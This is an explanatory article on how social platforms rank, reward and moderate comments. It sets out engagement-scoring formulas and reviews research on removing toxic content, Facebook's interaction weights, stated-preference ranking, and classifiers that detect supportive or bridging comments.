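# Promoting supportive comments on social platforms: ranking, rewards, prompts and their effects

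## Removing harmful comments and promoting supportive ones

Platforms that promote supportive comments try to raise the share of helpful, encouraging or thoughtful comments that people write and read. They do this through ranking, rewards such as likes and awards, and messages that appear while someone is writing. Researchers describe these measures as prosocial, meaning that they aim to benefit others or strengthen relations between people. Content moderation, the more familiar practice, involves deleting comments that break the platform's rules, hiding them, or moving them down the page.

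YouTube took down or withheld 1.25 billion comments in a single reporting period, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Of these comments, about 82% were spam and 82 million broke the rules on harassment. Software detected the comment first in 99.7% of cases.

### How a comment reaches its readers

Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* (a description last updated in April 2026) lists the steps Facebook follows to filter and rank comments. When a reader opens a thread, the software first holds back comments that the reader may not see, such as spam and comments covered by a country restriction. It then puts a few comments at the top because the reader, a friend or the post's author wrote them. It scores the rest, partly on their relevance to the post and their popularity with all viewers, and sorts them by score. Finally, it filters out comments that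 may break the rules.

The software scores a comment by predicting how likely the reader is to like it, how likely it is to draw meaningful replies, and whether it is relevant, insightful, funny or respectful. It demotes comments it predicts are abusive. Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system* describes a similar process, in which a comment ranks higher if the reader seems unlikely to report it. Neither description gives the weights, so an outsider cannot tell how much a respectful tone counts compared with popularity. Ranking mainly by predicted likes, replies and other countable actions is called engagement ranking, and it can favour hostile comments.

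Both removal and promotion can happen at any point along this path. In the table, "uprank" and "downrank" mean to move a comment higher or lower without removing it.

| Stage | What removal can do | What promotion can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Suspend repeat offenders | Show the norms of the forum |
| While writing | Block banned words | Suggest a second look or another wording |
| Scoring and ranking | Downrank likely abuse | Uprank supportive or constructive comments |
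| Display | Hide or delete | Pin or highlight a good comment |
| After readers respond | Delete after a report, with or without notice | Pass on likes, awards and thanks to the writer |

Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, similarly sort measures by whether they come before, during or after posting. They lean towards the early stages, arguing that the layout of a space influences how people behave in it.

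Much of this now happens among strangers. *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (Prosocial Design Network, 2026) cites a court filing in which Meta said people spend 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% of their time on Facebook on content from friends or accounts they follow. X moved the other way in July 2026, when it began to boost replies from people the reader follows, according to *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026). This changed which replies readers saw first without removing any.

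### The case for promotion

Deleting a comment teaches people at most what the platform forbids, and they learn nothing if it disappears silently. Two trials of silent filtering on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, support this. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 users. In 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments from half of the participants, but only after a member had reported them. Because reports come slowly, views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. From November 2023, the company therefore scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them. It used Perspective, a free Google tool that rates toxicity, meaning rudeness or hostility likely to make someone leave a discussion, from 0 to 1. Nextdoor hid anything that scored 0.70 or above from the test group's newsfeed, and that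 group's views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

Neither trial changed how often people visited, how much they wrote, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote, compared with the control group. The second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation.

Deleting comments has curbed later rule-breaking more than hiding them. Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, examined 412 million Facebook comments and found that automatic deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants. Hiding had small and statistically insignificant effects. Grüning and Katsaros point out that Facebook notified people when it deleted their comments but told nobody when it hid one, so the notification may explain the difference. But people learn from a deletion notice only what is forbidden. *Mind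 Your Ps and Qs* (2025) proposes a tool that would let moderators single out good contributions, and recommends that they name the qualities they are rewarding so that members know what to repeat. It leaves open whether such explanations measurably shift a community's norms.

The Nextdoor result also raises a concern about promotion. If users learn nothing when comments are demoted without notice, they may also learn little from unannounced promotion, though readers see the promoted comments and may copy them.

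A second argument concerns public opinion. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) states that platforms were removing and downranking hateful content on an unprecedented scale while people grew less satisfied with online speech and its moderation. The surveys behind that claim date from 2021 and 2022. Meta has since relaxed its rules, in January 2025, and Facebook then acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Discontent has lasted, however. MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something* describes a survey in which 64% of Americans thought social media had a mostly negative effect on their country, the same share as in 2020. This supports the argument only loosely, because the question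 covers social media in general. Support for restricting false or violent content has also slipped since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online*, which surveyed 5,123 US adults in early 2025.

### The case for removal

Kind replies do not cancel a threat. Someone who receives one has still received it, however many supportive comments the platform places above it.

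*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is the best summary of the harm to people who merely come across hate speech. It pools 55 studies published up to 2021 and gives effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a measure among people. In experiments, exposure worsened attitudes towards the groups under attack by about 0.41 SD and lowered trust between groups by 0.31 SD. It raised depressive symptoms by 1.1 SD, a very large effect, but that estimate is based on only two experiments. Hateful comments also drew more hateful comments, by about 0.51 SD, which adds to the number that promoted supportive comments have to outweigh. The review found no increase in support for political violence and no direct effect on hate crimes.

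Studies report more serious harm to the people the abuse targets. *Listen to Me! Target Perceptions of Digital Hate* cites findings of anxiety, depression, lower self-esteem and a reduced sense of safety offline. *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research*, a review of reviews, adds post-traumatic stress and, in extreme cases, suicide attempts.

There is evidence that removal reduces such harm. A German law, the NetzDG, fines platforms that fail to take down hateful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that after the law's introduction, posts became less hateful and people used the moderated platforms more. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. This is in tension with the null result on hate crimes in the review by Madriaza and colleagues,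 but their search ended in 2021, and a national change of law is a stronger test than most of the studies they reviewed.

Meta's relaxation of its rules in January 2025 allows a reverse test, but a much weaker one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. According to ASIS International, abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. A new president also took office that January, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of that event from the effect of the rule change.

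Platforms also remove some comments by mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. That error rate may be acceptable for removing threats. It is harder to defend for what Marsh (2022), in *Social Media Futures*, calls unpleasantness (low-level insults, or sharing a post purely so that others will attack its author). Marsh wants platforms to leave such comments up, prompt their writers to reflect, and let readers filter them out if they choose.

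This suggests that platforms can delete threats and hate speech and tell the author why, use prompts and ranking to address rudeness, and promote helpful comments. Grüning and Kamin combine these approaches in their definition of prosocial design, which fosters healthy interactions and treats people's safety, well-being and dignity as necessary for them. YouTube's stated policy already pairs "remove" and "reduce" with "raise" and "reward".

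### Four kinds of good comment

A platform that wants to promote good comments has to decide which comments count as good. Suppose a baker writes in a thread that a new cycle lane has replaced the parking outside her shop, sales are down, and she may have to close.

Ana replies that she is so sorry, will come by on Saturday, and can help with a letter to the council. Her comment is supportive, meaning that it offers empathy and help to another person, but it doesn't address whether the lane caused the loss. Ben doubts that it did, since the shops on Mill Road kept their parking and lost as much this spring, and he asks the poster what her monthly figures look like. His comment is constructive because it adds reasons, questions or experience without insult. It disagrees with the poster and doesn't comfort her.

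Carl writes, "With all due respect, madam, people who cannot adapt should not run shops." His comment is politely worded but expresses contempt. Dina says she rides the lane every morning and wants to keep it, but she also buys her bread there and thinks two loading bays on the corner might suit everyone. Her wording is bridging because it helps two camps relate to each other.

Bridging can also be defined by votes, where a comment counts as bridging if people on both sides approve of it. Suppose Emre calls whoever planned the drains on that street a fool, and both drivers and cyclists like his comment. It would count as bridging even though its wording is insulting. Saltz and colleagues name X and Polis, a public consultation tool, as services that have used this method.

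Politeness is the poorest guide of the four. A system that rewarded it alone could rank Carl above an angry customer with a fair complaint. Marsh raises the same worry when he asks whether telling someone to calm down fosters debate or merely polices their tone. The other three suit different settings. A support group for the bereaved needs more commenters like Ana, while a forum on tax policy needs more like Ben.

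### How researchers measure the effects

The most reliable studies randomly assign people to either a changed feed or the ordinary one. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. The Nextdoor trials used this method.

Often researchers cannot randomize because the event has already happened, so they look for a comparison group. In a matched comparison, they pair people who received something, such as a reward, with similar people who did not. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a non-randomized study of Reddit, reports that users whose posts received upvotes went on to break fewer norms than they otherwise would have. But the groups in any such study may differ in ways the researchers did not record. For example, people who attract upvotes may already be quicker learners. Horta Ribeiro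 reduced this problem by comparing Facebook comments just above and just below a cut-off in the rule-breaking score that the platform's software used to act on comments. Comments this close to the cut-off are nearly the same, apart from what the software does to them.

Both kinds of study usually depend on a platform's data or goodwill, but a browser-extension experiment does not. Volunteers install a small program that alters their feed before it appears on screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes one such experiment with 1,256 users of X, in which a language model scored posts for hostility between parties and the extension reordered the feed within moments. The extension described in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* could reorder, add or remove content on Facebook, X and Reddit. The method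 works on real feeds, but only in a web browser, and it changes only the volunteers' feeds, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a whole platform changed at once.

Many of these studies register their outcomes before the results come in, so that researchers can't later pick only the favorable ones. The outcomes listed in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) include mental health, support for partisan violence, affective polarization and empathy between groups.

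To compare outcomes on such different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the spread among people:

effect size = (average with the change − average without it) ÷ SD

Men's heights within a country typically have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 SD is like a 7-millimetre difference in height, which nobody would notice across a room, while 1 SD is like a 7-centimetre difference, which most people would notice. The Nextdoor trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 SD, or just over a millimetre on this scale, so their null results suggest that any effects were very small. A large percentage change can also be a small effect when measured in SDs. In the second trial, the average number of offensive posts a person viewed was 0.085 in the control group and 0.004 in the test group. This 95% fall is only about 0.17 SD, based on the control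 group's SD of 0.474, because most people saw hardly any such posts to begin with.

The standard measure of political feeling is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between a person's rating of their own side and their rating of the other, so someone who gives 80 and 25 has a gap of 55. Some studies report only the rating of the other side.

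Well-being studies rely on short questionnaires about the past two weeks. On the World Health Organization's WHO-5, people report how often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better. On the PHQ-8, people rate how often eight symptoms of depression, such as low mood or poor sleep, have bothered them, with 0 to 3 points per answer and a maximum of 24. The GAD-7 scores seven symptoms of anxiety the same way, up to 21. Lower is better on both, and clinicians commonly treat a score of 10 or more as a sign that someone needs further assessment. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-8 is about 5 points, an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations is half a point, which is equivalent to half the participants improving by one point on one answer.

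## Why feeds ranked by engagement often favour hostility

Most large platforms rank posts by how likely readers are to engage with them, so a post's tone affects its position only by changing how readers are likely to respond. An insult that draws forty angry replies can therefore outrank a kind post that forty people enjoy but don't respond to.

### How the score works

When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and followed accounts, and usually from strangers too. For each candidate it estimates the probability that this reader will take each of several actions. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten of them, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software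 multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p is the probability that the reader takes a given action, and w is the number of points that action is worth. Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook's software scores every post in a user's feed each time the feed refreshes, and can use more than 10,000 signals to do so.

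Suppose a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a comment 30, and two posts compete for the top of Sam's feed. In one, a neighbour thanks everyone who helped look for her lost dog. In the other, a man writes that cyclists have ruined the high street and deserve whatever happens to them. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sam's possible action | Thank-you post | Attack on cyclists |
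|---|---|---|
| Like (1 point) | 30% chance, 0.30 points | 5% chance, 0.05 points |
| Emoji reaction (5 points) | 10% chance, 0.50 points | 6% chance, 0.30 points |
| Comment (30 points) | 1% chance, 0.30 points | 8% chance, 2.40 points |
| Score | 1.10 | 2.75 |

Sam is six times as likely to like the thank-you post, but the attack on cyclists ranks first. Nearly all of its points come from the chance that he will comment. If the company cut the weight on comments to 5, the thank-you post would rank first, with a score of 0.85 against 0.75. With these numbers, the order flips at a weight of about 6.4. The formula doesn't account for what Sam would write, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

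Downranking reduces the same total, so it can fail when a post's score is high enough. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful, which usually pushed the post far down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a company data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

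### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

The example assumes that hostility makes people more active. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed a browser extension without knowing its exact purpose. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants.

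The extension hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, which roughly means that three in ten human raters would call it toxic. This removed about one item in fifteen and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The extension hid most of these items in less than half a second, and other posts moved up to fill the gaps.

People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and 0.6 fewer on YouTube, a drop of 7%. Their time on Twitter did not change measurably, although they opened it less often. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter, though the Twitter result was borderline. At 2022 prices, the two companies together lost around $440.

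An index combining all the measures of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Under a more cautious estimate of uncertainty, the result for the three platforms together became borderline, but the Facebook result held. The data came from heavy desktop users, who still saw everything on their phones.

Likes, posts and retweets hardly changed, but people opened the comments under a post 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. Likes are public and look like approval, but people can open a thread to watch an argument without anyone seeing. A ranking that relies heavily on clicks and time spent would therefore favour toxic posts more than one based mainly on likes.

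In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that respondents who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing for doing so. Respondents also seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones. Swearing without hatred made no such difference. People can therefore be curious about a hateful post and still wish they had not seen it.

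Two further results bear on what a platform would gain by acting. People who saw less toxicity spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, chiefly social media such as Reddit, so a company that cleans up its feed may lose attention to rivals. But they also wrote less toxic posts and comments themselves, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. (YouTube showed no clear change.)

In the Nextdoor trials, by contrast, hiding offensive content left people's own writing unchanged. The results probably differ because Nextdoor's filter had little to remove, whereas the extension removed a noticeable part of the daily feed.

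Reducing hostility does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that use of X rose slightly under prosocial ranking, while use of Facebook and Reddit fell.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Readers might be getting what they chose. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Facebook's *You and the Algorithm* (2021) objected to portraying users as powerless victims of manipulative systems.

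Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The newest-first set reflects whom a person chose to follow, with no prediction of what they will click. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged what the author was feeling, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

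Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. The political tweets also contained 0.24 SD more animosity towards the reader's opponents. After reading these tweets, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side. They also reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, which the researchers had not expected to rise along with anger and sadness.

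Overall, participants rated tweets in the engagement feed slightly higher than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the political tweets it selected lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, though at least for political tweets, that extra time is poor evidence that people like what they see.

Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole, and they had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so it also affects what appears in the newest-first feed. X has since changed its ranking, so the sizes of these effects apply to the system as it was in early 2023.

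### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook once tried to build a feed around supportive exchange, which it measured by counting comments and reactions. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. His examples included a friend seeking advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Facebook would also continue to demote posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that his product teams' goal would now be "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

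The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021).

Facebook put together a first version of the new measure in just over a month. As Metz recounts in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to see how much more their authors then posted. From this work came a table of points. Three news reports give the values:

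| Action | Hagey and Horwitz | Metz | Merrill and Oremus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5 | 5 from 2017, cut to 4 in 2018 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 | Not given |
| Reply to an event invitation | 5 or 30 | 15 | Not given |
| Longer comment | 30 | 30 | Up to 30 |

The three reports differ mainly on event invitations. They all draw on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it makes it unlikely that the main values were misread.

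Metz adds two details that show how loosely the points tracked support. First, Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people interacting merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A longer comment from a stranger still earned 9 points, the same as nine likes before any multiplier. Second, a comment counted as longer if it had at least five different words or symbols, so "people like you are the problem here" qualified but "Get well soon" did not. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the documents contained no mention of a survey about the content of posts or comments. Facebook had asked people which types of response they valued, then rewarded those types regardless of what the responses said.

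As the company had hoped, the fall in comments slowed, more people used Facebook daily, and users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. That November, a company researcher found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and sites. Bad news may explain this correlation by attracting both clicks and gloomy comments. In other memos, staff blamed the weight that the ranking gave to reshares, among which they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be unusually common.

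The "angry" reaction provides better evidence, because Facebook eventually changed its weight and looked at what followed. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic political posts and health misinformation. Managers turned down several proposals to treat the emotions differently. In 2020 the company first cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and in September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Merrill and Oremus reported that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. They do not say whether the company used a control group, but if the finding is right, rewarding angry reactions had not been increasing activity.

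By April 2020 the count of meaningful interactions had become a goal in itself, and Facebook was slower to make changes that it expected to reduce it. That month a team proposed to stop boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, which the company had already agreed to do for civic and health information. According to the team leader's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if it materially reduced the count.

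The company disputed the larger story. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the memos were about what the feed promoted, not how those divisions began. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change was no "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. This is a fair point, and it means the 2018 change is evidence about a shift in weights within engagement ranking, not about what Facebook would have been like without engagement ranking. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied for the company to the newspaper's whole series, accusing it of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of ascribing false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees.

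### What publishers and parties began to post

Neither the experiment with hidden posts nor the audit of Twitter accounted for changes in what people post. A change to the whole platform also affects which posts are worth writing, and the evidence for this comes from people who wrote for Facebook's feed.

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The company's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding readers.

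Political parties described the same pressure. In a Facebook report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, so they used them. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

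These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame a platform for its own campaign. The 80% is an estimate by the people who wrote the posts. But they were admitting to something that reflected badly on them, and they did so separately in several countries. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public political pages in Spain rose by 43%. This is weaker evidence about ranking than it seems, because the count covered the 15 months after the clashes about Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers however posts were ranked.

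The rewards may also go to rather few people. Researchers classed 6% of posts as toxic in a sample of more than 20 million from Bluesky, a network similar to X. They then built an engagement-driven ranking modelled on those of X, Facebook and TikTok. According to Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, feeds of this kind tended to amplify a small number of accounts that excel at provoking a response, favourable or not. A reader of such a feed would see these accounts repeatedly and could easily mistake their tone for the general mood.

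### Whether feeds return low mood to the reader

Engagement ranking might also worsen a user's low mood through a feedback loop. A person who feels low lingers on sad or hopeless videos, the software predicts more lingering and shows more of them, and the person feels even lower. Recent studies support parts of this loop, but none has followed anyone through all of it.

Carole Leung of the University of Texas at Dallas and her colleagues published a pilot study in June 2026, summarised for clinicians in epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026). Sixty students, most of them women, watched videos from their own TikTok or Instagram feeds and trending videos from new accounts. As they watched, the researchers recorded the balance of electrical activity between the left and right front of the brain. Relatively more activity on the right is associated with more negative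 emotion.

Students with more symptoms of depression had fewer positive videos about friendship and romance in their own feeds, and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers adjusted for sex and total screen time. Their brain activity was also closer to the negative pattern, but only while they watched videos from their own feeds. Across all students, average brain activity did not differ between personal and trending videos, and students liked their own feeds more.

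The study measured mood and feed at the same time, so it does not show whether the feed lowered the mood, the mood shaped the feed, or something else, such as a recent break-up, affected both. There is some evidence that mood shapes the feed. Hasan, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, showed 838 people a simulated version of Twitter and found that those with more symptoms of depression had a stronger preference for posts that express distorted, overly negative thinking. On a real platform, ranking by engagement would lead to these people being shown more such posts.

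*Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* reports interviews with 27 young people in the UK aged 14 to 19. Participants brought screenshots of their TikTok and Instagram recommendations and described how their moods and the recommendations influenced each other. They knew a good deal about how the feeds worked but felt they had little control. Interviews can show how such a loop would feel, but not how common it is.

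One result from the browser extension suggests that feeds may adjust slowly, at least to what people stop doing. Participants could no longer click on toxic posts on their computers, yet after six weeks the platforms were still sending them as much toxicity as they sent the control group. However, this result concerns toxicity rather than sadness, and the platforms still received ordinary data from participants' phones. The Dallas team is now collecting data on teenagers aged 13 to 16 for a possible long-term study, which could show whether a teenager's feed or mood changes first.

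### Signals other than engagement

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences and counts a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, on seeing one, cannot resist reading the comments and perhaps replying. More toxic posts would raise this user's engagement and leave them worse off. One common explanation for why the two kinds of preference differ is that clicking is quick and half automatic, while answering a question makes people stop and think.

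A platform can ask. It can show some readers a short survey ("Do you want to see posts like this?"), train software to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the prediction to the score:

new score = engagement score + (v × probability that the reader would say yes)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Sam would say yes to the thank-you post and a 20% chance that Sam would say yes to the attack on cyclists. If the weight v is 5, the same as for an emoji reaction, the thank-you post scores 1.10 + 3.00 = 4.10 and the attack scores 2.75 + 1.00 = 3.75. The thank-you post now ranks above the attack, even though the weight on comments is still 30.

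This differs from what Facebook did in 2017, when it used surveys to set the points for each type of action and then went back to counting actions. Platforms collect clicks constantly, but few people fill in surveys or press a button such as "do not recommend". Milli and colleagues give this shortage of answers as the reason engagement still dominates ranking. They describe several ways to get more out of a few answers. Software can count a click only to the extent that clicks of that kind predict what people say they value. It can also track whether people come back to the platform later, on the theory that a return visit reflects a more considered judgement than a pause in scrolling.

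Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the twenty or so tweets that each participant had judged, ranked those with a "yes" first, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility between parties than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

The drop in hostility, however, came almost entirely from tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and tweets by political opponents became rarer. People mind insults aimed at others less than insults aimed at themselves. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook found that engagement ranking showed people more from their own group than their stated preferences would have. But that research defined groups by race or religion, and people may prefer their own political side more deliberately.

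Judging the tweet itself, as well as asking what the reader wanted, removed much of the problem. Readers could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other party, instead of at random, such hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. A platform might do better still because it has thousands of posts to choose from. Respectful tweets from political opponents were probably scarce among the twenty being ranked, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

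## How software recognises supportive comments

A platform has to judge the tone of millions of comments within moments of people posting them. To do this it uses a classifier, software that reads a text and scores how strongly it shows a given quality. Developers built most of these classifiers to find abuse. The best known is Perspective, the free Google tool that Nextdoor used in its filtering trial. In 2024 Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, added experimental scores for qualities a platform might want to promote. These scores, which Jigsaw calls bridging attributes, identify bridging content from its wording rather than from votes.

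### Defining the qualities

Stray and colleagues used these attributes in two of the five feeds they tested, and the definitions below follow theirs. The examples for reasoning, curiosity and personal story come from Saltz and colleagues at Jigsaw, who call reasoning "constructiveness". The examples for respect and compassion come from *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024).

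| Attribute | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points that add to a fuller understanding of the topic, without disrespect or provocation | On whether the public will grasp climate change: "I don't think they will until we outline the economic benefits" |
| Curiosity | Attempts to clarify or ask follow-up questions to better understand another person or idea | "In these surveys, are Democrats asked what they mean by 'Republicans'" |
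| Compassion | Identifies with or shows concern, empathy, or support for the feelings or emotions of others | "I am here to tell you that it really will work out okay!" |
| Respect | Shows deference or appreciation to others, or acknowledges the validity of another person | "Thanks, didn't know there was a term for it." |
| Personal story | Includes a personal experience or story that supports the comment's statements | "Four years ago I was eating dinner at the home of a lifelong friend" |

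Another attribute, affinity, covers interests or outlooks the writer shares with someone else. In the thread about the cycle lane, Ana's offer of help shows compassion. Ben's comparison with Mill Road shows reasoning, and his question about monthly figures shows curiosity.

Small changes in a definition can change what a platform promotes. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues define respect as courtesy towards views that differ from the writer's own. *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, the page by Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues that accompanies their data, gives the looser wording in the table, under which any thank-you qualifies. A platform trying to bring opponents together would want the stricter version.

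### Labelling the comments

Software learns what counts as a supportive comment from examples that people have labelled. The dataset contains 11,973 comments that readers left on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Seven raters in the United States labelled them for reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion, and for two hostile qualities, alienation and moral outrage. Each comment received four ratings.

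Raters usually work alone from written instructions. In this study, the researchers hired them through a staffing agency, trained them in small groups, and changed the definitions when the raters found them hard to apply. Compassion was hard to apply because some people took it to mean understanding what another person thinks, and others sharing what that person feels. Once labelling began, the groups met weekly to discuss difficult comments.

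Schmer-Galunder and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Compared with an earlier dataset of similar size, labelled in the usual way, alpha was 0.63 rather than 0.19 for curiosity, 0.44 rather than 0.22 for compassion, and only 0.44 rather than 0.31 for reasoning. The raters discussed their answers every week, which tends to make people converge, so some of the improvement may reflect a shared habit rather than a better reading of the comments. Even with these discussions, they often disagreed about what counts as compassionate.

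The data limits what a classifier can learn in two ways. Supportive comments are scarce, so Jigsaw first used an existing model to select comments likely to show the qualities, and raters were less likely to see kinds of support that the model missed. The raters were also politically one-sided, which is a weakness in data for software meant to find common ground between parties. None placed themselves at the centre or to the right of it, and one reported that it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics.

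### Training and testing

Jigsaw labels each comment with the share of raters who said it had a given quality. If six out of ten call a comment constructive, its label is 0.6. With only four raters, one person changing their mind moves the label by 0.25. The developers then take a version of Google's PaLM 2, a language model that has already learned general patterns of English, and adjust it until its scores come close to the labels.

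The resulting score estimates how likely a reader is to see the quality in the comment, not how much of it the comment contains. So a plain "sorry for your loss" could score higher on compassion than a long, moving letter that some readers find ambiguous.

To test the model, developers set aside some labelled comments before training and have the model score them afterwards. They often summarise the results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comment with the quality scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Stray and colleagues report 0.87 for reasoning and for curiosity, 0.91 for compassion, 0.95 for personal story and 0.96 for respect.

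These are good results, but even a classifier with a high AUC can mislabel many comments when the quality is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are compassionate and a platform wants to put a badge on them. It must choose a threshold, the score above which a comment gets the badge. With an AUC of about 0.91, one threshold might badge 80 of the compassionate comments and 135 of the other 900, so most badges would be wrong. A stricter threshold might badge 50 compassionate comments and 27 others. About two-thirds of the badges would then be right, but half of the compassionate comments would go without one. A feed that only sorts comments by score doesn't need a threshold, though the same errors still affect the order.

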